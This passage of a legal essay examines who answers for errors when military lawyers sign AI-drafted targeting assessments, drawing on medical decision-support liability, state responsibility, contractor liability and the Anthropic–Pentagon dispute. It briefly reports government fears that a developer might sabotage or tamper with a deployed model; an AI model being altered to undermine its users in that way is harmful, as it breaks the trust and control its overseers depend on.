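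*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* begins with a fictional scene based partly on Cohen's own observations. A pager wakes an Army lawyer who is four months into a deployment and has worked 120 consecutive twelve-hour shifts. In the operations centre, more than a hundred people have spent months looking for the man now on the screen. The commander asks, "Can I kill him?" The lawyer thinks the man is too close to a building but could justify a yes with a little creativity. The commander will remember the answer when he writes the lawyer's evaluation.

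The effect of an AI draft on this scene depends on the draft's conclusion. If the conclusion is that the strike is lawful, a lawyer who disagrees has to contradict a document as well as a commander at three in the morning. If the conclusion is that the strike is unlawful, the lawyer has some support for an unpopular answer. But the lawyer can also rephrase the facts and ask the AI again, and a commander who knows this may ask the lawyer to try.

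Cohen wants the Army to rewrite its professional rules and to stop commanders from evaluating the lawyers who advise them on operations. The Army already evaluates military judges separately. Doing the same for these lawyers would remove their most obvious reason to give a convenient answer, but would also make them somewhat less close to their commanders. Baker and colleagues quote Phil Breedlove, a retired general who commanded NATO forces in Europe, as saying that a new commander first needs a relationship of "complete trust" with the lawyer. If a commander sees the lawyer as an outside inspector, the lawyer may hear about a strike later, or not at all.

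Separate evaluation would not help much with the major's workload, though, because even a lawyer who is completely free to say no needs time to find the grounds for doing so.

### The major in Variant A

The major signed the draft without noticing that it left out the warning to the clinic, and patients died. Signing it was not aiding and abetting under either test, since the major neither knew of a crime nor meant to assist one. The strike itself may not have been a war crime.

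The professional case against the major is much stronger. A lawyer advising on an attack on a medical facility should know that the facility's protection doesn't end until a warning has gone unheeded. A major who checked the draft only against the American doctrine's legal appendix, which also omits the warning requirement, could claim to have done some work, but supplying what the appendix leaves out is a large part of the job. If the major never consulted Article 13 or the equivalent rule in the Geneva Conventions, a disciplinary panel could find a lack of competence as well as a failure to review.

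The major's best defence is that somebody else set the shift, which allowed eighteen minutes for each assessment. The Delaware judge's leniency suggests that a tribunal might take this into account. The defence would be more persuasive if the major had complained about the workload or marked the assessments as unreviewed. Instead, the major signed all 40 without comment, which told the colonel that a lawyer had examined them.

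An American major could be charged with dereliction of duty or reported to a state bar, though the bar might struggle to get classified evidence. A letter of reprimand and no further promotion are more likely. Even those would require investigators to examine how the legal assessment was written, as well as the intelligence and the colonel's approval, and to notice that a sentence was missing from the assessment.

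## What medical law says about decision-support software

Doctors have used decision-support software for much longer than military lawyers have, and patients who are harmed can sue. Medicine therefore has more law than any other field on professionals who act on a machine's advice. Most of the cases are American civil suits for damages, so they can't settle whether the colonel or the major in the clinic case committed a crime. They are more useful for deciding how thoroughly a careful professional must check a recommendation before acting on it.

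### Malpractice and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The dispute is often about whether the doctor breached the duty by giving care that fell below the required standard. American courts traditionally measured that standard by custom, so a doctor met it by doing what others in the same specialty would have done. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides by the Stanford law professor Mello, contrasts this with a 2024 Restatement, an influential summary of American law that does not bind the courts. Under the Restatement, a doctor must give the care that similar providers regard as competent, and it is no defence that many others give "similarly deficient care".

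The newer wording matters to anyone who uses software in a hurry. If every radiologist in a city spent ten seconds on each AI report, one of them could defend doing so under the custom standard, but probably not under the Restatement.

Software can also mislead by failing to give a warning. In Mello's invented example, an AI tool scans hospital records every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, reaches 25 per cent. It sends no alert for a man whose readings were already unusual after surgery, and he dies. The tool is more accurate than the screening it replaced. Whether the nurse was negligent depends on whether a competent nurse would have watched him more closely anyway, and on what the hospital had told its nurses about the tool. The missing warning in Variant A raises the same difficulty, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

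A hospital can be vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, but the patient must first show that the employee was at fault. It can also be liable for its own negligence, for example in how it trains staff or maintains its systems. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, describe a case against St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta for allegedly failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. They advise hospitals to agree in their contracts with developers on how to divide liability. The developer could agree to pay for errors in the software's output, and the hospital for errors in how its staff use the software.

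### The learned intermediary rule

The maker of a dangerous product normally has to warn the people it may hurt. For prescription drugs, nearly all American states let the maker warn the doctor instead. The doctor is the "learned intermediary", who understands the warning and decides whether the patient should have the drug.

How the rule applies to software that recommends the drug is unsettled. *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018) discusses a New Jersey case, *Skounakis v. Sotillo*. A doctor prescribed phendimetrazine and liothyronine to a woman who wanted to lose weight, and she died of a blocked coronary artery. A company had supplied the doctor with a program that allegedly endorsed the combination. Her widower sued the doctor and the company.

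The trial judge ended the case because the widower's expert, a cardiologist, knew nothing about software. The appeal judges reversed this in March 2018. They reasoned that the expert only had to say whether the drugs were appropriate, which is a medical question regardless of how the doctor chose them. The same reasoning would help in a military inquiry, because a lawyer who knows Article 13 of Additional Protocol I could testify that a legal assessment was wrong without being able to explain how the language model produced it.

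The appeal judges did not decide whether the learned intermediary rule protected the company. The label on liothyronine warns against using it for weight loss and against combining it with drugs like the other one. Weiss asks what would follow if the program had told the doctor to read the labels and she had gone ahead regardless. The company could then argue that it had warned the intermediary. But its position would be much weaker than a drug maker's, even if the doctor was careless too, because a drug maker relies on a label that gave the right advice, while the company would be relying on one that contradicted its own recommendation.

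### The independent-review test

American law also uses the doctor's judgment to decide which software the government has to check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and these can include software. In December 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

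1. It does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

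A program that fails any of these is a device, so its maker may have to meet FDA requirements before selling it.

The FDA's current guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, is not binding. It replaced a version issued on 6 January, which had replaced a 2022 text that drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). For software to meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how the program reaches its recommendations, what data they used and how well it did in trials. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted data. The most important information should come first, because doctors are unlikely to read a long explanation.

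The FDA does not think software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. It also says that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, gets worse in urgent situations. A program that predicts heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking and test results can go unregulated, but one that predicts it for the next 24 hours counts as a device. National Law Review notes that the 2026 text moved most of the discussion of urgency from the third condition to the fourth, so urgency is now treated as affecting whether review is possible.

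The FDA still reads the law as exempting only programs that offer options rather than directives. But it now declines to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

The test has a large gap because it depends on what the maker intends the software to make possible, not on what doctors do with it. A program with a perfect explanation passes even if every doctor clicks "accept" without reading it. Since exempt software doesn't go through the FDA's device review, the doctor's reading of the explanation may be the only outside check.

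### Eight combinations of advice and decision

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, set out the best-known analysis of when a doctor is liable. They imagine a woman with ovarian cancer and an AI tool that recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug. The dose may be standard or non-standard, the recommendation may be right or wrong for her, and the doctor may follow it or reject it. That gives eight combinations, with these probable results under the law as it stood in 2019:

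| The software's advice | The doctor | The patient | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and right | Follows it | Unharmed | No |
| Standard and right | Rejects it | Harmed | Yes |
| Standard but wrong | Follows it | Harmed | No |
| Standard but wrong | Rejects it | Unharmed | No |
| Non-standard and right | Follows it | Unharmed | No |
| Non-standard and right | Rejects it | Harmed | No |
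| Non-standard and wrong | Follows it | Harmed | Yes |
| Non-standard and wrong | Rejects it | Unharmed | No |

In four of the table's eight rows, the patient isn't harmed and so has no claim. In the other four, the doctor is liable only for giving non-standard care, whether or not the software was right. A doctor who gives the standard dose is therefore never liable, even in the sixth row, where the software recommended a better dose and the patient was harmed because the doctor ignored it.

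A hospital that employs the doctor may also have to pay in the two rows marked "yes". In the third row, where the software gave standard advice that was wrong for this patient, the doctor has a good defence and the patient would have to try suing the maker. In the sixth row, the patient probably has nobody to sue, since the software was right and the doctor did what doctors normally do.

The law gives cautious doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. MedTech Dive reported this as one of Price and colleagues' main worries, because it gives up the benefit of software that outperforms people. They expected the law to change, and thought AI might one day become part of the standard of care. The 2024 Restatement makes that easier. Once competent doctors regard checking the tool as part of the job, a doctor who ignores its correct advice can no longer use the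 fact that other doctors ignored it too as a defence.

### What mock jurors make of it

In the United States, juries of laypeople usually decide the malpractice cases that reach a verdict. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether laypeople judge doctors as the legal analysis predicts. In March 2020 they gave about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of the chemotherapy story. The tool recommended either the standard 900 milligrams every three weeks or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision. About a third failed the comprehension checks, which left 1,356 participants.

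Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, whom they surveyed in 2023 and 2024. They included the doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinion often decides the case. Higher numbers are better for the doctor in the story:

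| Advice and decision | Predicted result | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Not liable | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Liable | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | Liable | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | Not liable | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

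(The published text gives the German doctors' third figure as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

The first two rows fit the prediction, but the last two do not. According to the prediction, a doctor who gave five times the normal dose because software recommended it should have been rated lower than one who refused. Instead, the Americans in 2020 rated the first doctor higher, and none of the later groups showed a meaningful difference. The software's advice seems to give a doctor some protection when departing from standard practice.

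The size of this protection is less certain. Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a successful replication, and the pattern did hold, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The ratings are also not verdicts, and all but one of the averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant accepted that a reasonable doctor might have done the same, even though the patient was harmed. Participants also read only a short story about one drug and did not hear from opposing experts.

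A second set of experiments, on radiology, is closer to the colonel's choice between listening to a warning and overruling it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. When AI had also missed the bleed, half did, but the difference is too small to mean much with groups of this size. When AI had found the bleed, nearly three-quarters did.

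These results changed when people learned how often the software is wrong. One group was told that the AI had missed the bleed and was given its false omission rate, the share of its "all clear" results that are wrong. Only a third of that group sided with the patient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people otherwise imagine AI "gets everything perfect". Error rates also helped radiologists who had contradicted the software.

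The same group then tested the order of work in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) found against the radiologist. When the radiologist had read the scan first without AI and again with it, 74 of 140 did (52.9 per cent). The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from looking twice and how much from looking first without help. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

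Together, these experiments give a doctor who fears a lawsuit a reason to agree with the software. Following it offers some legal protection when it is wrong, and overruling it weakens the doctor's defense when it is right. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients bear the burden of extra scans and tests. A military lawyer has a similar incentive if the assistant keeps a log, because contradicting the assistant will look bad if it turns out to have been right, while agreeing with it requires no explanation.

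### Liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, argue that the doctor ends up with the liability for mistakes that belong to the whole system. They take the term from the heat sink, a piece of metal that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. (Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared himself "a potential liability sink" among his conflicts of interest.)

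Lawton and colleagues criticise an arrangement in which software makes a recommendation and the doctor accepts or rejects it. The doctor didn't choose the software, may not know that it works worse for some ethnic groups, and can't see how it reached its answer. But guidance in the English health service requires a professional to make the final decision. Software makers have a commercial reason to favour this arrangement, because a product that supports a doctor reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one that makes diagnoses. Lawton and colleagues compare the arrangement to Tesla crashes in which Autopilot handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

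The doctor is also the easiest person to sue. To win against the maker, a patient must find and prove a defect in an opaque program, and in England and Wales software sold without hardware may not count as a product. To win against the doctor, the patient needs only ordinary evidence of negligence, and the doctor has a solvent employer who can pay the damages. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that even when the employer pays, the lawsuit harms the doctor professionally and personally, and a maker that never pays has little reason to improve the software beyond what it needs to sell.

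*Sampson v. HeartWise*, an Alabama case, best supports the theory. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for heart tests in August 2015 after his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff did the tests and sent the data to HeartWise, a Texas company, whose employees entered the data into its software. FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which reproduces the opinion, records that no doctor reviewed HeartWise's report before it went back to the clinic. The report marked his heart ultrasound "normal". A doctor at the clinic read it, and a nurse practitioner told Sampson, as his mother remembered it, that he was healthy. He collapsed 17 days later and died of an inherited heart condition.

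HeartWise claimed in a brochure that its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". In court, the company called its product "a screening program, not a diagnostic program" and argued that any duty lay with the clinic and its doctors. It won on the negligence claim. According to Mello and Guha, the judges relied on a licence that left the final decision to the physicians, and on HeartWise not being a healthcare provider under state law. The claim against the doctors could go to trial. The contract helped leave the physicians exposed to liability, which is very nearly what Lawton and colleagues describe.

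However, the doctors acknowledged that they had never asked the trial judge to throw out the negligence claim against them, so the claim's survival is weak evidence of how much they were entitled to trust the report.

Other courts have allowed claims against software companies to proceed. In *Skounakis*, the appeal judges put the software company back into the lawsuit along with the doctor. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court let stand a claim that the software company's confusing screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. Mello and Guha searched 803 cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injuries from software, medical and otherwise. They found that courts treat developers inconsistently, and that patients' claims often fail because they can't identify a specific defect.

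The theory describes a real weakness in the law, but the decided cases don't show that doctors are regularly held liable for software's mistakes. The rulings in *Sampson* and *Skounakis* settled which claims could continue, not who was at fault. In 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still found too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study, and according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, there is no clear framework for claims against its developers. Most malpractice claims settle privately, so doctors could be bearing liability that researchers can't count.

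Doctors may worry less with experience. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, British radiologists felt exposed before a chest X-ray tool arrived, but soon became comfortable overruling it. Their comfort doesn't establish their legal risk, and the mock jurors' responses suggest that they may be too comfortable.

### Applying medical law to the strike on the clinic

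The independent-review test transfers best to military legal advice, and the assistant in the clinic case would do badly on it. A legal assistant that interprets drone footage is like medical software that interprets scans. If it outputs only "lawful", the major can't review the basis for that verdict. Eighteen minutes is arguably too little time for a real review, and a strike on a moving target may allow less. In Variant D the assistant answers soldiers directly. The medical exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, and the same reasoning applies to soldiers, because neither group has the training to catch a bad answer.

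The same assistant might pass if it drafted assessments weeks before a planned operation, quoted the rules it applied and listed the unknowns. In Variant B, a draft that followed the FDA's advice on unknowns would have shown the major the date of the record and the fact that nobody had confirmed the building was empty.

It would have helped less in Variant A. An explanation shows which rules the software used, but only a reader who already knows the law would notice that one is missing.

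The duty to warn also applies to military software, if the warning reaches the right person. A drug label is available to the doctor who writes the prescription. A supplier of military software deals with a procurement office, so a note about known errors could stay in the contract file without reaching the major who signs the drafts. Under a rule modelled on the medical one, that note shouldn't protect the supplier, because the office doesn't judge individual strikes. When advice goes straight to soldiers, there is no learned intermediary.

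The eight combinations give sensible answers about reasonable reliance if the law of war takes the place of standard care. In Variants A and D, somebody followed advice that was non-standard and wrong. In Variant C, somebody rejected advice that was standard and right. A doctor would be liable in all three cases. In Variant B, the assistant states the law correctly but gets the facts wrong. This is closest to standard advice that turns out to be wrong, for which a doctor would not be liable. But the comparison assumes that the doctor examined the patient competently, so a major who could easily have checked the record and didn't would have a weaker defence.

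The similarity between medical law and the law of war is partly coincidental. Medical negligence requires an injury, so a careless doctor who injures no one owes no damages. But a commander who fails to take feasible precautions has broken the law of war even if the bomb doesn't go off.

The biggest difference between medical and military use is that patients or their families can sue the doctor. Sampson's widow brought a claim, which is why the HeartWise licence, the brochure and the path of the test data are public. People hurt in a strike can rarely sue the armed force or its suppliers, so nobody outside the military can force it to hand over the equivalent documents. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to weigh four things before they adopt a tool: how likely errors are, how likely somebody is to catch them, how much harm they would do, and how likely the injured are to obtain compensation.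 If an armed force used the same list, a tool that could kill a ward full of patients would score low on the last item because the victims lack legal remedies, not because the tool is safe.

In medicine, people also find out what happened to the patient. Sampson's family paid for an autopsy, which showed that the word "normal" had been wrong. Hospitals follow patients for years, which lets researchers calculate a false omission rate. For a legal assistant, the equivalent would be how often it had missed a legal obstacle when it reported none. To calculate that, an armed force would have to review strikes that nobody had complained about, including strikes on buildings in territory it doesn't control. Without that review, the major can't show a tribunal the kind of figure that made mock jurors more lenient.

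A court can ask another cardiologist what a competent cardiologist would have done. It will have more trouble finding an outsider who can say how long a competent military lawyer spends on an AI draft, because the lawyers who do this work are serving officers, the drafts are classified, and the practice is too new to have settled standards. The American Bar Association's opinion on AI doesn't specify how long a review should take or list the checks it should include. If lawyers at other headquarters sign as many drafts as the major does, the major will be tempted to call that the standard, an argument the Restatement rejects.

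Finally, a patient agrees to treatment, and a doctor gives it for the patient's benefit. American hospitals are still debating whether to tell patients that AI played a part, and Mello would decide based on the risk of physical harm and whether the patient could act on the information. The patients in the targeted clinic haven't agreed to anything. The major, who is the learned intermediary here, isn't their lawyer and owes professional loyalty to the armed force that may bomb them. The closest the patients come to having a say is the warning under Article 13, which the draft in Variant A leaves out.

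## What states and suppliers answer for

If the strike on the clinic broke the law of war, the colonel's state is responsible for it, even if the colonel, the major and the soldiers committed no crime. Under international law, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, is the state's own conduct. This rule is in Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts apply many of them as customary law.

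Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". A 1907 Hague Convention, which binds the United States, contains nearly the same rule.

### Responsibility without a guilty person

Article 4 applies whichever tool a state's organs use. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper on cyber weapons, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out that writers on autonomous systems often turn to Article 8 instead. Article 8 concerns people outside the state's organs who act under the state's direction or control, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) reads it narrowly. In a 1986 case about Nicaragua, the court held that a state could finance and equip a rebel force, and even select its targets, without becoming responsible for everything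 the rebels did. Applying that test to an army's own software would complicate the simple question of whether the state is responsible.

Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, add that people who delegate a task to a machine keep their legal duty. This holds whether the machine makes a finding of fact, such as identifying a vehicle, or a finding of law, such as classifying the vehicle as a lawful target.

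In Variant A, the state has therefore breached the duty to warn, whether or not the colonel committed a war crime. The state is also responsible for the shooting of the wounded in Variants C and D. Variant B is harder because the duty to verify a target requires only feasible checks. If everyone involved made a reasonable mistake, the state may not have broken the law either.

A claimant could reply that the state is a single legal person and must answer for what all its agencies knew. At Minab, an analyst's note about the school reportedly never reached the people choosing targets. It is unsettled whether a court would combine the analyst's knowledge with theirs. If it did, state responsibility would cover cases where no one person knew enough to be at fault.

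### Who can claim, and what states pay

The claimant under these rules is normally another state. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Iran sued at the ICJ, and in 1996 the United States settled without admitting legal liability, paying $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians on board. The settlement ended the case before the judges ruled on the crew's mistake.

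Iran would struggle to bring a similar case over Minab. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. In 2018 it also announced it was ending the friendship treaty that Iran had relied on in the airliner case.

Individual victims seldom have a claim of their own. After Colonel Klein's strike on the tankers near Kunduz, relatives of the dead sued Germany. Its highest civil court rejected their claims in 2016, holding that neither international law nor the German law on official liability entitled them to damages. Germany had already voluntarily paid $5,000 per family. After the strike on the hospital in Kunduz, the American military offered $6,000 for each person killed. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people and injured about twenty, the United States paid the victims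 and their families $4.5 million. The difference probably reflects the power of the victims' government more than the size of their losses.

Liability can sometimes force a state to explain an attack. In 2022 a court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled farmhouse in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state had not adequately shown why its forces considered it a military target. Such judgments are rare, though, and a state that prefers secrecy can decline to explain, lose the case and pay. Compensation comes from the public budget, so the people who made the decision need not lose anything.

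A state can accept responsibility towards another state without having to tell its own parliament what happened. Malik and colleagues examined six oversight bodies, including the intelligence committees of the US Congress, and found that at most one could lawfully receive a notice about a particular cyber operation within 72 hours of its authorisation. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude current operations.

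### American barriers to suing a supplier

Families who sued the US government over a strike would probably lose before a judge considered the facts. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives limited consent but, as the law firm Freshfields explains, preserves immunity for claims arising from combatant activities. The Act also preserves immunity for claims over injuries in foreign countries.

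Some of the airliner victims' families sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992. It reasoned that a military in combat owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it attacks, even by mistake, and that allowing a suit against the suppliers would create that duty indirectly.

Suppliers can also use the government contractor defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. The court held that a supplier is protected from liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. This defence is harder to apply to a language model than to a hatch, because no specification can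 list every answer a model should give.

In April 2026 the Supreme Court made it easier to sue military contractors. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was injured in a suicide bombing at a base in Afghanistan. He claimed that Fluor, the contractor that employed the bomber, had failed to supervise him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor ... Are Not Preempted* (2026), lower courts had blocked Hencely's claim because the military was in command at the base. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a contractor shares the government's protection only for conduct that can be considered the government's own, and Fluor had allegedly gone against the government's instructions. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says the new test is whether the government required or authorised the contractor's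 specific conduct.

If the colonel in Variant A is American, a patient's family might sue the developer of the assistant. The developer would argue that the bomb killed the patient and the military ordered the bombing. The family could reply that the military ordered the strike but did not order a legal draft that left out the warning. Their chances would depend on the developer's contract. If it required the developer to follow the 2018 targeting doctrine, whose legal appendix omits the warning, the developer would have a good defence. If it required an accurate statement of the law of war, the omission would look like the developer's own failure.

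The family would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death, even though a major and a colonel both approved the strike. Their claim is also weaker than Hencely's, because he was a soldier whom a contractor had allegedly failed to protect, while the patient died in an attack on the building. The 1992 reasoning about people under attack might still defeat their claim.

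The government could also intervene to keep evidence secret. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, five men accused a Boeing subsidiary of planning the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, and in 2010 an appeals court voted six to five to dismiss the case because it saw no way to try it without risking disclosure. The target folder, the prompts and the assistant's draft would raise the same problem. The dissenters in Hencely's case worried about demands for sensitive documents like these. Congress could still restore the contractors' protection by statute.

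### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective product causes death, injury or certain other losses, claimants can seek compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

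The directive has no general exemption for military products, unlike the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. So it could in principle cover an assistant that a company sells to the Dutch armed forces. The commander's part in the decision would not in itself reduce the company's liability, because under the directive an injured person can recover in full from a manufacturer even if someone else contributed to the harm.

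A claim over bad legal advice would face a particular difficulty because the new directive excludes information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice likewise held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. A supplier could argue that "you may attack" is only information, while a claimant would argue that the defect is in the software that generated it. The claimant has the better argument if the product is meant to produce reliable legal answers, but no court has yet decided this under the new rules.

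The directive also doesn't govern software supplied only to American forces. A family suing from a war zone would need a European court with jurisdiction and a reason to apply European law. A soldier injured in an exercise in Germany would have a simpler case. NATO bought its version of Maven in 2025, too early for the directive to apply, unless a later version counts as a new product.

### How contracts divide responsibility

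Palantir says the militaries using its software are responsible for the targeting decisions. The Pentagon's position, an official told Lyngaas, is that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The two positions are consistent, since the supplier assigns responsibility to its customer, which assigns it to its own personnel. Neither settles what the supplier is responsible for if the software gets the law wrong.

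Sari and Evans write that the law of war binds the state that deploys a system but doesn't require companies to make their products comply. A ministry may then have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law. Sari and Evans want Britain's Ministry of Defence to tell companies early and in detail what the law requires. The ministry's main guidance on military AI has nearly 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law.

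A contract can create the missing duty, for example by requiring the developer to test the assistant on attacks against medical facilities and to report any errors it finds. After Hencely's case, such a term would also make it easier to show that a faulty product went against the government's instructions. Companies will probably charge for the extra risk. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their prices.

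### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Litigation has made one supplier's arrangements with the military unusually public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers. The usage policy banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but this was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts. Once the military had a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it or shut it down, so it could correct a fault only by training a replacement.

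If Claude Gov had repeatedly left out the warning to hospitals, Anthropic would have learned of it only from its own tests or from a customer. The developer knows how its model was trained and where it tends to fail, while the military knows what advice its officers have received from it. Unless they share this information, the military may not recognise a pattern of errors, and the developer can't correct it. For legal advice, a duty to exchange error reports would be more useful than either ban.

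The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label, giving the military up to six months to change suppliers.

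The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their commanders, not a company, must decide how the country fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them during an operation to request an exception to a ban. He also warned that the company might disable or change the model during a war. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of the model.

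Anthropic says that it accepts the military's authority over military decisions, but that it knows its models' weaknesses and Claude was not reliable enough for the two banned uses. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also argued that the government was punishing it for criticism protected by the First Amendment.

Both sides have won in court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had no evidence that the company would sabotage its own model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The day after Hegseth formally approved the label, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another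 supplier.

A second case, in Washington, concerned the same label under a different statute. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

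On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree.

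Neither outcome would change much for the clinic, because an assistant that drafts a legal assessment for a major to sign is neither an autonomous weapon nor a tool for spying on Americans. Shoker and Dorsey similarly complain that AI companies' "red lines" in general draw attention away from the decision-support tools already in use. They want states to prove before deployment that such tools can operate within the law, and companies to supply the information states need to do so.

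The phrase "all lawful uses" also doesn't specify who decides what is lawful. In practice the military's own lawyers do, and if they sign Claude's draft assessments without checking them, Claude's drafts in effect set the limits on its own use.

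## Responsibility gaps and diffusion told apart

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody fairly can be. They developed the idea for machines that act on their own, but an assistant that drafts legal advice leaves the decision to a colonel. Someone may therefore still be responsible for errors in the drafts, even if the supplier doesn't know about them because it can't see how the military uses its model, and the lawyer doesn't know because he signs the drafts unread.

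### The argument for a gap

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over it.
2. Nobody has enough foresight or control over a machine that learns.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm such a machine does.

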